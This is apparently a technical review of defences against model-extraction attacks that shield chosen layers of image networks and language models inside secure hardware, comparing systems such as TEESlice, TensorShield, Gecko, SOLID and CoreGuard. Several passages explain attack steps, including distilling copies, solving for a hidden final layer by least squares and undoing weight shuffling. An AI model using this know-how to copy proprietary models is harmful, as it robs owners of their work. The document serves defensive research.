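ResNet18 is the fairest test of how much accuracy is lost by freezing the backbone, because there the victim model and the backbone are the same network. The slices have to match the accuracy that fine-tuning reaches by changing every weight. They fell slightly short, with an average relative loss of about 1.5% over the four datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, below the 79.14% minimum that the tolerance allows. The ResNet18 results on CIFAR-10 and STL10 were also below their minimums. Perhaps all three fell short because the pruning rounds measured accuracy on different images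 from the final test.

Even so, slices spread across the network recovered nearly all the accuracy that eNNclave lost with a private last layer. This suggests that the owner's private contribution is small but not confined to the last layer. We can't tell from this result where the contribution is largest, because a share of the arithmetic doesn't show how deep in the network the slices that survived pruning were.

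The method also seems to work on language models. Zhang and colleagues applied it to BART, an early transformer language model, on three text classification tasks. The attacker averaged 55.49% accuracy, compared with 56.05% when the TEE shielded the whole model and 81.46% when it shielded nothing.

Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to large language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way of fine-tuning them cheaply. LoRA leaves a table of weights *W* unchanged and learns two narrow tables, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

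$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow tables *A* and *B* have a width of 8, *W* holds 16.8 million numbers and *A* and *B* together hold 65,536. Private training changes only *A* and *B*, so the owner can shield those and expose *W*. Li and colleagues report that their version protects a large language model as well as shielding the whole model would. Many owners already fine-tune with LoRA, so they need no extra step to separate private weights from public ones.

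### Scoring the differences after training

Turning a finished model into a TEESlice model requires training it again, which takes about as long as the original fine-tuning. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for models already trained in the ordinary way. The method scores each tensor, one of the tables of weights that make up a network's layers, by how much a thief would gain from it.

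The score of tensor *k*, which has *n* weights, is

$$I_k = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i^k} \, \Delta w_i^k \right) \times \left( 1 - \cos\left( f(M_{\text{victim}}^k), f(M_{\text{public}}^k) \right) \right)$$

The first factor is the tensor's importance in training. *L* is the training error, and each term in the sum estimates how much a recent change to one weight altered that error. A helpful change lowers the error and makes the term negative, so the score has to use the size of the reduction. The second factor compares heat maps, *f*, from the victim model and the public model. The maps are computed at this tensor with a technique called Grad-CAM, and they show which parts of an image most influence each model's decision. If the same parts influence both models, the cosine similarity is near 1 and the second factor is near 0.

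Three invented tensors show how this works:

| Tensor | Weights | Total reduction in error | Reduction per weight (millionths) | Similarity of heat maps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,000 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.95 | 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.40 | 10 × 0.60 = 6.0 |
| Late | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 |

The late tensor contributed the most to training in total, but that contribution is spread over a million weights. The early tensor contributed the most per weight, but it has a good public substitute. The middle tensor gets the highest score, so the owner would shield it first.

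These adjustments correspond roughly to the two conditions that make a layer worth shielding. The similarity factor lowers the score of tensors that a thief can replace with those from the public model. This factor is only a rough guide, because two networks can attend to the same part of an image and compute different things from it.

Dividing by the number of weights is meant to account for relearning, because Sun and colleagues argue that attackers can easily train large tensors themselves. They cite theoretical work according to which very wide networks make nearly the same decisions each time they are trained. This argument is less convincing when the attacker has under 1% of the training data. Dividing by size might be easier to justify as a way to save secure memory.

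The score only ranks the tensors. To decide how many to shield, the owner simulates the attack with the top *k* tensors hidden and looks for the smallest *k* that keeps the thief within about one percentage point of the black-box baseline. A full attack would take 100 passes through the data, but Sun and colleagues found that the surrogate's initial error and how fast it falls predict the outcome well enough to stop after 20 passes at most. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, hiding the top nine tensors gave almost the same curve as hiding everything, but hiding the top seven did not.

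For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, shielding about 8% of the weights, in tensors from both early and late layers, gave roughly the same protection as shielding all of them. The first layer lost most of its score because its heat map looked much like the public model's, as expected from the transfer experiments. A tensor at the start of the third of ResNet18's four layer groups kept its high score because its heat map had changed a lot. Heat maps had also changed in the first two groups, so fine-tuning had affected some early layers. Shielding the last four layers covered more than 85% of the weights but did not stop the attack.

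Across four image networks and four datasets, attack accuracy averaged 1.03 times the black-box baseline. Both factors in the score helped. ElasticTrainer, an earlier method that ranks tensors only by their importance in training, had to hide more than three times as many weights to reach the same protection.

This result is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Zhang and colleagues' argument. If every weight trained on private data gives the thief something useful, leaving 92% of them exposed should have helped the attack. One explanation is that fine-tuning changes most weights too little to matter.

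Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they broke ShadowNet, a system that disguises exposed weights by adding noise and shuffling the filters (the small pattern detectors in an image network). They removed the noise, then matched each filter to the most similar one in the public model. This put more than 95% of the filters back in the right position, which would not have worked if fine-tuning had changed them much. An owner can therefore shield only some of what differs from the public model, provided there is a way to tell which parts matter.

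With TensorShield, though, the owner chooses which tensors to shield by simulating one attack, Knockoff Nets, and Sun and colleagues measure the protection with an attack of the same kind. A thief who trained the surrogate differently might get more out of the exposed weights. The risk is much smaller with TEESlice because its exposed weights contain nothing private.

The test was also fairly easy because the protected model had less accuracy for an attacker to steal. The ResNet18 that Sun and colleagues protected was only 60.72% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.94% for the one Zhang and colleagues trained.

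TensorShield runs some of the tensors it counts as protected on the GPU instead of in the TEE when that would be faster. It disguises them first, and the TEE later undoes the disguise. The system did this for larger images but did not need to for the small CIFAR-100 ones. Sun and colleagues themselves call ShadowNet's fixed disguise easy to reverse, so an owner might prefer to keep such tensors in the TEE and accept the delay.

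### Whether a public encoder makes the private part easier to copy

Keeping the private weights separate from the public ones stops a thief from copying them, but the private part may still be easy to imitate. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a different setting, without a TEE. The private model stays on a server, and the system also aims to hide the user's input from that server. The user runs a public encoder, a frozen pre-trained network, on their own device and encrypts its output. The server applies its private predictor with homomorphic encryption, which allows it to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the user can decrypt the answer.

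This design divides the model much as eNNclave does, and the same worry applies. A pre-trained network's final features discard most of the image and keep what helps tell objects apart. If the private predictor uses only those features, a thief only has to learn a simple mapping from features to answers. Wei and colleagues call this the feature-space shortcut.

Gecko therefore takes features from every level of the encoder, which gives 52 groups for a 50-layer network. A fixed random projection compresses each group to 2,000 numbers, and the private predictor receives all 104,000. The predictor is a single linear layer, with a learned weight for each group that sets how much that group contributes.

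In the main test, the attacker queried a model trained on Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, and received the probability of every class instead of only a label. Gecko's accuracy was 95.48%. With 6,400 queries, an attacker who started from the same kind of public network and trained all of it reached 85.71%. An attacker who froze Gecko's exact backbone and trained only what came after it reached 83.38%, and one who also froze the random projections reached 55.81%. Access to the exposed components therefore gave the attacker no advantage over downloading a public network.

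But 85.71% is about nine-tenths of Gecko's accuracy. When most of a model's performance comes from the public encoder and the service returns probabilities, the black-box baseline is high, and no choice of what to hide can lower it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that exposing the encoder adds no risk.

Two smaller experiments on CIFAR-10 are more informative about what to hide. In one, Wei and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, then protected only some of the neurons in its first two layers and exposed everything else. The attacker could not use the partly exposed network as it stood, but with 5,000 queries reached an accuracy 43 to 44 percentage points higher than against a fully protected network. This supports Zhang and colleagues' warning about exposing weights that private data has changed, although it tests only one way of choosing what to protect.

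In the other experiment, Wei and colleagues tested the shortcut by building a version of Gecko that used only the final features but kept about the same number of inputs to the predictor. With 200 to 5,000 queries, attackers copied this version 19 to 27 points more accurately than the full version.

The public encoder contained nothing private in either version, so the argument about fine-tuning differences implies that neither leaked anything. One was still much easier to steal because its private function was simpler. The protected share does not reflect this, because a model that is easy to imitate stays easy to imitate even when the owner shields all of it. An owner who chooses the private weights before training is also choosing what kind of model to build, and should compare the attack accuracies as well as the protected shares.

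Wei and colleagues also give a mathematical account of the ideal case. Let *F* be the private function, *P* everything exposed, and *H* the uncertainty that remains about *F*. Under their conditions,

$$H(F \mid P) = H(F)$$

so seeing the exposed part leaves a thief exactly as uncertain as before. One condition is that no private data has influenced *P*, which a frozen public encoder satisfies. Another is that the features preserve everything about the input, which Gecko's compressed features only approach. Uncertainty is also not the same as difficulty, since a thief may know nothing about a function at first and still learn it from a few hundred answers. Wei and colleagues use the theorem as a guide to design, and rely on the attacks to measure the risk.

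Gecko's accuracy casts some doubt on how general the eNNclave result is. With a frozen encoder and a single private layer, Gecko reached 93.51% on CIFAR-10, almost matching a fully encrypted ResNet50 at 93.62%. Gecko's use of features from every level cannot fully explain this, because an ordinary classifier on the final layer of the same public network was usually about as accurate. Gecko's public network may have been better than eNNclave's, or Zhang and colleagues may have set up eNNclave unfavourably. The accuracy an owner loses by leaving the backbone unchanged probably depends more on the backbone and the task than the 34% figure suggests.

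### When the approach is available

All these methods need a public model to start from. If an owner trained a network from scratch on private data, every weight is private and differs from any public model's. The owner could rebuild the network on a public backbone, but only if one suits the task. A backbone trained on photographs might work badly for the radar model of Huang and colleagues, and TEESlice would then have to keep more or larger slices to stay within its accuracy tolerance.

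However, public encoders sometimes work well on tasks unlike those they were trained for. Wei and colleagues recognised spoken digits from pictures of the sound, using a network trained on photographs. Its accuracy was 96.76%, slightly higher than the 96.33% they got with a network trained on audio. Recognising ten spoken digits is an easy test, though, and Gecko reached only 76.28% on CT scans of organs. A classifier built in the standard way on the same public network did no better, at 75.94%. Without a comparison to a network fine-tuned throughout, we can't tell whether the task was hard or the public features were poor.

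An owner who has already trained a model has fewer options. eNNclave, TEESlice and Gecko all require retraining, with the private weights kept separate from the start. TensorShield does not, but the owner needs the original public model, the private data and a record of how the weights changed in training. An owner without that record can make one by fine-tuning the model for a little longer. Of the four methods, only TEESlice has results for language models. Sun et al. and Wei et al. tested only image-style networks.

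## The case for shielding the early layers of a language model

Experiments on language models support the opposite advice, to hide the early layers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, hid two of the 80 layers of Llama2-70B and then tried to copy the model. The copy kept about 75% of the original's performance when they hid the last two layers, but about 22% when they hid the first two, no more than when they hid all 80.

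The SOLID system is for customers such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside service, and so wants to run and fine-tune a vendor's model on its own machines. The vendor keeps a few layers in secure hardware and leaves the others open for the hospital to train. Which end of the model the vendor hides makes little difference to the hospital. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama2-70B solved 62.40% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test with its first two layers hidden, 62.53% with its last two hidden, and 64.06% with nothing hidden. The vendor can therefore choose whichever end better protects the model from theft.

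The same team had proposed hiding early layers in a 2024 workshop paper, *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions*. Hiding one layer of Llama2-7B with the paper's method, EX-Priv, made the model about as hard to copy as hiding all 32.

### Early, late and whole-model shielding compared

These models are transformers, which turn each token of a text into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to its input. After the last of these layers, a linear layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses the scores to pick the next token.

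In the main attack, Huang and colleagues copied the exposed layers, collected answers to 51,000 prompts, and trained the whole copy on them. Half of the prompts were exam-style questions and half were general instructions. They then tested the copy on 16 benchmarks and computed the distillation ratio

$$R(I) = \frac{\text{average score of the copy when the layers in } I \text{ are hidden}}{\text{average score of the victim model}}$$

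A ratio of 100% means the copy is as good as the original. The last two columns convert the ratios to protected shares.

| Model | Layers hidden | Ratio, early hidden | Ratio, late hidden | Ratio, all hidden | Protected share, early | Protected share, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 | 21.7% | 74.9% | 22.6% | 1.01 | 0.32 |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | 30.8% | 86.2% | 31.4% | 1.01 | 0.20 |
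| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 26.4% | 64.1% | 26.1% | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 2 of 32 | 29.2% | 87.9% | 25.6% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2 of 24 | 35.0% | 89.6% | 33.8% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

For Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, the late layer in the table is the second-to-last layer. The benchmarks are averaged differently for Llama2-70B, so its ratios are not directly comparable with those for the smaller models.

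A ratio of 22% is roughly what guessing achieves. With all of Llama2-70B hidden, the thief's copy scored 50.82% on a test with two options per question and 23.01% on one with four, and it solved 0.03% of the GSM8K problems. The copy did just as badly when only the first two layers were hidden.

More data did not help the attacker much either. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of prompts from 51,000 to 500,000, the ratio for Llama2-7B with its first layer hidden went from 25.3% to 25.8%. With the last layer hidden it went from 86.5% to 96.9%. (These two comparisons use the same averaging as the Llama2-70B row.)

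Hiding late layers did protect some abilities. With the last two layers of Llama2-70B hidden, the attacker's copy matched the original's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but scored only about half as well as the original on GSM8K, a math test (27.75% against 53.15%). Half of the attack prompts came from MMLU's training questions, so an attacker who wanted the model's math ability might do better with different prompts.

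### What the attacker puts in the gap

The attacker in these experiments fills the shielded layers with random weights, whereas the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work on image networks uses layers from a public model. This is the most important difference when comparing the two sets of results.

The argument for hiding late layers in image networks relies on the attacker being able to download a good early layer. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker can't, so their results don't contradict that argument. They measured only whether an attacker can relearn a hidden layer from scratch, and found that early layers are much harder to relearn than late ones. It is a separate question whether features in transformers also go from general to specific with depth, as they tend to in image networks.

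It is fair to assume that an attacker will start from random weights if the vendor trained its model from scratch. Another company's first layer may have the wrong width, and even if it fits, its features will be in a different order and won't match those the layers above were trained to use. The assumption is much less fair if the vendor fine-tuned a public model. An attacker targeting a fine-tuned Llama2-7B can start from the first layer of the public Llama2-7B instead of random weights.

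The assumption also makes the black-box baseline unrealistically low. If all of Llama2-70B is hidden, this attacker must train a 70-billion-weight model from scratch on 51,000 examples, which is hopeless. A real attacker would train a public model on the victim's answers instead. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an attack, in which the attacker trained a small public Llama model on the answers of a larger Qwen model. The trained model did clearly better on hard mathematics problems than it had without those answers.

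A higher baseline alone would not weaken the case for hiding early layers, because an attacker who starts from an unrelated public model doesn't use the exposed layers. But a chance-level score for the copy would then be a poor measure of how much of the model's ability an attacker could get by other means.

### Why an early layer could be harder to relearn

An attacker who has every earlier layer can solve for a hidden final linear layer if the model returns its scores, as with an image classifier. Say there are two features and one output score, and the hidden weights are 2 and −1. A query with features (1, 0) returns a score of 2, so the first weight is 2. A second query with features (1, 1) returns 1, so the second weight is −1, and the attacker has recovered the layer exactly with two queries.

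With *d* features the attacker needs *d* independent queries. If *H* is a table with one row of features per query and *Z* holds the returned scores, the least-squares estimate of the weights is

$$\hat{W} = (H^\top H)^{-1} H^\top Z$$

Extra queries average out any rounding in the scores. Llama2-70B has 8,192 features at this point in the network. If the interface returns all the scores for every generated token, a few dozen long answers would supply enough rows.

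An attacker can recover part of a language model's final layer without having any of the earlier ones. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial models through their public interfaces.

An attacker can't solve for the weights from text alone, any more than from a classifier's labels, and has to train a replacement. Each word reveals even less if the model picks words partly at random. Having only the output text is still less of an obstacle than having only an image classifier's labels, because a 200-token answer contains 200 choices and a classifier gives one label. Huang and colleagues trained on answers in their main attack and still recovered most of what the late layers did. Least squares would not have worked on the layers they hid anyway, because those were whole transformer layers, which are not linear.

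Now suppose the owner hides the first layer, and the attacker sees only the final output. Take a chain that handles a single number. The hidden first layer multiplies its input by 1, and three later layers, all known to the attacker, each square what they receive. The attacker guesses that the hidden weight is 1.05. For an input of 1, the copy computes

$$1.05 \;\to\; 1.1025 \;\to\; 1.2155 \;\to\; 1.4775$$

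where the correct answer is 1. A 5% error in the first layer has become a 48% error in the output. In a hidden last layer it would have stayed at 5%.

With only one weight, the attacker could undo the squares by taking roots. The first layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights and 31 non-linear layers after it, so no such formula exists, and the attacker can only adjust the weights in small steps and check whether the final answers improve. But real layers don't necessarily magnify errors the way squaring does, because each one adds to its input instead of replacing it, and a trained network may dampen small errors.

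A more serious problem with this explanation is that the attacker in SOLID's setting can see the output of the hidden first layers, because the next layer runs outside the secure hardware. In the toy chain, an attacker who put in 1 and saw 1 come out would immediately know the weight.

Huang and colleagues tested this by recording the outputs of the hidden layers and training the replacement to reproduce them, without using the rest of the model. On Llama2-70B the ratio was 22.4%, still at the level of guessing, compared with 77.4% for the same attack on the last layer.

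That result is surprising because each token gives the attacker 8,192 numbers to match, far more information than a choice of word. Errors in later layers also can't affect the training, since those layers take no part in it. Perhaps the replacement came fairly close and the later layers magnified the remaining error. Or perhaps the training settings suited this task badly, and a more careful attacker would do better. An owner relying on SOLID would want to know which explanation is right, but can't tell from the benchmark scores alone.

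### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for hiding early layers. They consider a simplified transformer with *L* layers, each computing

$$\varphi_i(X) = X + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XQ_i (XK_i)^\top}{\sqrt{d_Q}\,\lVert X\rVert^2}\right) X$$

Here *X* has one row of numbers per token, and *Q* and *K* are the layer's tables of weights, with *d<sub>Q</sub>* columns each. The softmax function produces positive weights that sum to 1 in each row, so a layer adds a weighted average of all the tokens to each token. The layer has no feed-forward step.

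The owner hides one layer, at depth α*L*, where α is between 0 and 1. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The sizes of the victim's *Q* and *K* tables never exceed some bound *D*.
- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do, and none is all zeros.
- The exposed layers in the copy are identical to the victim's.
- The attacker's weights for the hidden layer come from a continuous probability distribution, as they might after training with some randomness.
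- *L* goes to infinity, and the output is rescaled to have length 1.

By the theorem, there is a critical depth α\* between 0 and 1. If α < α\*, the copy's output almost surely has rank one for every input. In the proof, this happens because every token ends up with the same row of numbers, so the tokens become indistinguishable. If α > α\*, then for some victim model, the output has rank above one on at least one input, whatever weights the attacker uses. The layer at depth α\* is the transition layer.

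The proof splits the numbers into a part that all tokens share and the differences between tokens. According to the proof, each layer doubles the shared part and multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, where β is below 1 and depends on *D*. A randomly replaced layer introduces some shared part, and the (1 − α)*L* layers after it keep doubling it. The differences can grow to at most (1 + β)<sup>*L*</sup> times their original size, so the shared part wins if

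$$2^{1-\alpha} > 1+\beta, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \alpha < \alpha^* = \log_2 \frac{2}{1+\beta}$$

With β = 0.5, α\* is about 0.415, which in a 32-layer model would cover the first 13 layers. The intuition, as in the squaring example, is that an early layer has more layers after it to magnify the damage.

But the same thing also happens in a model with no hidden or replaced layers. Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1, and each layer adds to a token's value a weighted average of both, with a weight of 0.75 on its own value and 0.25 on the other's. The values are 5.5 and 2.5 after one layer, and 10.25 and 5.75 after two. The sum doubles each time, from 4 to 8 to 16, while the difference grows only from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The difference therefore shrinks relative to the sum, and with enough layers the two tokens become indistinguishable.

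In this simplified setting, then, the intact victim model also collapses unless the shared part of the input is exactly zero. So for ordinary inputs, the theorem doesn't describe a copy that fails where the original works. When the shared part is zero, the proof seems to contradict itself. One of its lemmas states that every layer exactly doubles the shared part, whatever its weights, so replacing a layer can't make a zero shared part nonzero.

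The condition on the attacker's weights, that they come from a continuous distribution, is also very weak. Weights drawn from a tiny range around the correct ones meet this condition, so an almost perfect replacement would count as a certain failure under the theorem. The theorem does not explain why early layers are hard to relearn, so the case for hiding them must depend on the experiments.

### Where the transition falls in real models

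Huang and colleagues located the transition by hiding a fixed number of layers, attacking the model, then moving the hidden block further up and attacking again.

In Llama2-7B, hiding any one of the layers that Huang and colleagues tested in the first half held the ratio to about 30% to 32%, close to the 31.4% for hiding everything. Hiding a later layer gave less protection. The ratio was 37% with the 17th layer hidden, 51% with the 21st, 69% with the 25th and 86% with the 31st. Huang and colleagues put the transition at layer 14, but protection seems to decline gradually from there rather than drop sharply.

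The transition's position also varies widely between models. In Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers, it was reported at layer 24. In the two Phi models, only the first block protected well. Hiding the first two layers of Phi-2 held the ratio to 29%, while hiding the next two let it rise to 56%. The theorem can't predict any of these positions without a value of β for the real model. The first layers were safely before the transition in all four models, so hiding them is the sensible default, but "early" can mean anything from the first two layers to nearly the first three-quarters of the network.

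### Choosing how many layers to hide

To choose the number, an owner could hide one layer, attack the model, hide two, attack again, and stop when the result matches whole-model shielding. That means training a copy for every step. SOLID replaces the attacks with a score called distillation difficulty:

$$DD(I) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_0(I))\right]$$

To compute it, the owner puts random weights in the hidden layers *I*, leaves everything else alone, and measures the model's average error in predicting text, $\mathcal{L}$, without any training. Huang and colleagues used 1,500 sample texts. SOLID hides the first layer, then the first two, and so on, and stops at the smallest number *l* for which

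$$DD(\{1,\dots,l\}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, DD(\{1,\dots,L\})$$

where ε is the owner's tolerance. For Llama2-7B, randomising everything gave an error of 11.19, so a tolerance of 5% sets the bar at 10.63. Randomising just the first layer gave 11.11, and SOLID stops there. Both errors are slightly worse than choosing evenly among the model's 32,000 tokens, which would give ln 32,000, or about 10.4. One scrambled layer at the bottom is enough to make the whole model useless.

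Hiding only part of a layer was not enough. Hiding just the first layer's key table (*K*) left the copy with 85% of the model's performance. Hiding all four of the layer's attention tables left it with 56%, and hiding the feed-forward step as well reduced this to about 30%.

The score measures how much damage a missing layer does, not how hard the layer is to relearn. In the image networks of Masarczyk and colleagues, resetting the tunnel layers ruined performance even though a single linear layer could replace them with little loss. Huang and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that training moves the weights of a very large network only slightly, so the error before training predicts the error after it. This argument can't be true in general, since the attack on a late layer succeeds because training repairs the damage.

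Still, the score predicted the distillation ratio well in the two 7B models and the two Phi models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was only −0.33 in OPT-350M, a model with 350 million weights. Hiding middle layers worked best in that model, though nothing worked well. The protected share was 0.29 for the first block, 0.48 for the best middle block and 0.37 for the last.

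Huang and colleagues treat OPT-350M as too small or shallow for the method, but depth can't be the explanation, because Phi-1.5 has the same number of layers, 24, and hiding its first two worked almost perfectly. OPT-350M was also barely better than guessing on many of the benchmarks, so there was little performance for an attacker to steal or for the score to predict.

### The argument that no small set of layers is enough

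Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CoreGuard*, reject the idea of shielding only a few layers at either end of the model. They argue that a language model's main value is its general ability, which lies in its whole backbone. A thief may want to take the exposed layers, replace the missing ones, and fine-tune the result for a different task from the one the owner sells the model for, possibly with plenty of labelled data. They argue that a few hidden layers contain too few weights to be hard for this thief to rebuild.

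For the same reason, Li, Luo and colleagues consider it insufficient to shield only small task-specific parts, as TEESlice does. Their objection applies only if the backbone is private, which TEESlice's is not. It does apply to a company that trained its own model on private data in a field such as finance or medicine, where they point out that comparable public models are scarce.

Their answer is to disguise the weights in many layers while still running those layers on the fast processor. An earlier system from the same group, by Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, works in a similar way. Suppose a layer multiplies the features (5, 7) by the weights (2, 3) and adds the results, giving 31. The owner ships the weights in the wrong order, as (3, 2), and a thief who runs the layer gets 29. The TEE knows the order and swaps the features to (7, 5), which gives 31 again. In symbols,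 if π is the table that does the shuffling,

$$(x\pi)(\pi^\top W) = xW$$

A real layer has thousands of features, so an attacker can't feasibly guess their order. The TEE also masks the numbers it sends out, as in TEESlice. Here the masking stops an attacker from working out the order by comparing inputs with outputs.

TransLinkGuard has the TEE reorder the features for every layer. This takes under 0.1% of the model's total arithmetic, but the features must move repeatedly between the TEE and the fast processor. Li, Luo and colleagues estimate that ShadowNet, an older shuffling scheme, would need 448 such transfers per token on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, or about 1.3 seconds per token on a phone. CoreGuard avoids most of these transfers by also shuffling each layer's output weights, so the features leave each layer in the order the next one needs and the TEE has to put them in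 order only once.

Disguised weights are a weaker guarantee than hidden ones, and researchers have broken such schemes before, as Zhang and colleagues did with ShadowNet.

TransLinkGuard's experiments also directly compared hiding the first layer with hiding the last, and hiding the first did not protect the model better. Li, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned five transformers for particular tasks and gave the attacker about 1% of the training data. Across 20 combinations of model and task, attack accuracy averaged 1.81 times the black-box baseline with the first layer hidden and 1.73 times with the last layer hidden. Each choice did better in ten of the combinations.

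The results for LLaMA2-7B conflict most clearly with SOLID's:

| Task | Nothing hidden | First layer hidden | Last layer and output layer hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 42.68% | 15.92% | 3.15% | 1.04% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 68.34% | 45.01% | 26.34% | 4.51% |
| Spider (database code) | 35.81% | 8.91% | 5.83% | 3.15% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 71.00% | 13.50% | 17.00% | 0.00% |

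On GSM8K, the protected share was about 0.64 for the first layer and 0.95 for the last. On ChatGLM-6B, the other large model, hiding the first layer worked better for mathematics and code, while hiding the last worked better for reading and medicine.

Part of the difference comes from what "the last layer" includes. Li, Xie and colleagues also hid everything after the last transformer layer, including the output layer that scores the vocabulary, which Huang and colleagues left exposed. In LLaMA2-7B the output layer has about 131 million weights, and an attacker with a few hundred examples will never see most of the vocabulary. Hiding late layers may therefore work better than SOLID's tests suggest if the owner also hides the output layer and the attacker has little data.

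This doesn't explain why hiding the first layer protected the model so much less in one study than in the other. With the first layer of Llama2-7B hidden, Huang and colleagues recovered none of its ability on GSM8K, even with 500,000 prompts that included 20,000 on mathematics. Li, Xie and colleagues recovered more than a third of the accuracy with about 75 problems, roughly 1% of the task's training set. Their victim model was a specialist and their attacker trained on the same task, but it is hard to see how 75 problems could rebuild a random first layer when 500,000 prompts could not.

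The two attackers may have filled in the hidden weights differently. Li, Xie and colleagues follow the attack of Zhang and colleagues, who used public weights, but they say only that their starting copy has the same architecture as the victim. A public first layer would explain why the attack got so far with so little data. But their black-box attacker reached only 4.51% on SQuAD, and a public LLaMA2-7B trained on several hundred reading questions should do much better, which suggests the starting weights were random. Their table is a reason to doubt how widely SOLID's result applies. But until someone repeats the comparison and states the starting weights, we can't tell whether the attacker relearned the early layer or replaced it with a public one.

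## Which shielded layers stop an attacker who has the public model?

Zhang and colleagues tested image networks against an attacker who filled in the shielded layers with layers from a public model. Shielding the last layer did not stop the attack, and neither did shielding the first four. The attacker's copy was on average 3.92 times as accurate as the black-box baseline with the last layer shielded and 4.03 times as accurate with the first four shielded, compared with 4.28 times with nothing shielded.

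### The set-up

Zhang and colleagues made 12 victim models by fine-tuning public AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 models on each of four datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and UTKFace (faces to be sorted into four racial categories).

As usual, the attacker saw only the model's output labels and could make fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. That allows about 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10 but only five on CIFAR-100. UTKFace has 19,800 training images, so the attacker gets fewer than 198 labels, again about 50 per class.

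The two ways of shielding came from existing systems. The choice to shield the last layer came from DarkneTZ, and the choice to shield the first four came from Serdab, a 2020 system by Elgamal and Nahrstedt. Serdab shields those layers to hide a user's input from a cloud server, not to stop anyone from copying the model.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked three defences that do not choose layers by depth. Shielding the 1% of weights with the largest values held the attacker to 3.91 times the baseline. SOTER, which shields a random fifth of the layers, held it to 3.76 times. ShadowNet, which disguises the weights, left the attacker at 4.28 times, the same as no protection. Even if an owner could have picked the best of the five defences in each case, the attacker would still have reached about 3.5 times the baseline.

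### The last layer against the first four

Take ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The attacker reached 81.63% with nothing shielded and 15.41% with everything shielded. Shielding the last layer left the attacker with 70.11%, and shielding the first four left 78.01%. The protected shares are

$$\frac{81.63 - 70.11}{81.63 - 15.41} = \frac{11.52}{66.22} \approx 0.17 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{81.63 - 78.01}{81.63 - 15.41} = \frac{3.62}{66.22} \approx 0.05$$

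Hiding the last layer therefore achieved about 17% of what hiding the whole model would have achieved, and hiding the first four achieved about 5%. The same calculation for all 12 cases gives:

| Network | Dataset | Nothing shielded | Last layer shielded | First four shielded | Everything shielded | Protected share, last | Protected share, first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 83.72% | 77.15% | 63.58% | 24.38% | 0.11 | 0.34 |
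| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | 56.60% | 41.57% | 46.48% | 10.68% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| AlexNet | STL10 | 76.55% | 75.17% | 69.06% | 15.26% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| AlexNet | UTKFace | 90.01% | 88.74% | 82.92% | 48.62% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.91% | 87.55% | 93.94% | 19.88% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 81.63% | 70.11% | 78.01% | 15.41% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| ResNet18 | STL10 | 87.45% | 86.03% | 85.05% | 21.66% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
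| ResNet18 | UTKFace | 90.78% | 85.65% | 84.65% | 45.41% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.95% | 87.76% | 91.34% | 14.62% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 72.78% | 63.68% | 72.19% | 10.93% | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| VGG16 | STL10 | 90.03% | 89.17% | 89.33% | 18.97% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VGG16 | UTKFace | 91.51% | 87.60% | 89.60% | 45.46% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Shielding the last layer gave the lower attack accuracy in seven cases, and shielding the first four layers gave the lower accuracy in five. If each option were equally likely to do better in each case, a split at least this uneven would occur about three-quarters of the time. The average protected share was 0.10 for both.

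The last layer comes out slightly ahead in Zhang and colleagues' averages because they divide accuracy by the black-box baseline. This gives more weight to cases with low baselines, where the last layer happened to do best. A point of accuracy counts for over four times as much on VGG16 with CIFAR-100 (baseline 10.93%) as on AlexNet with UTKFace (baseline 48.62%).

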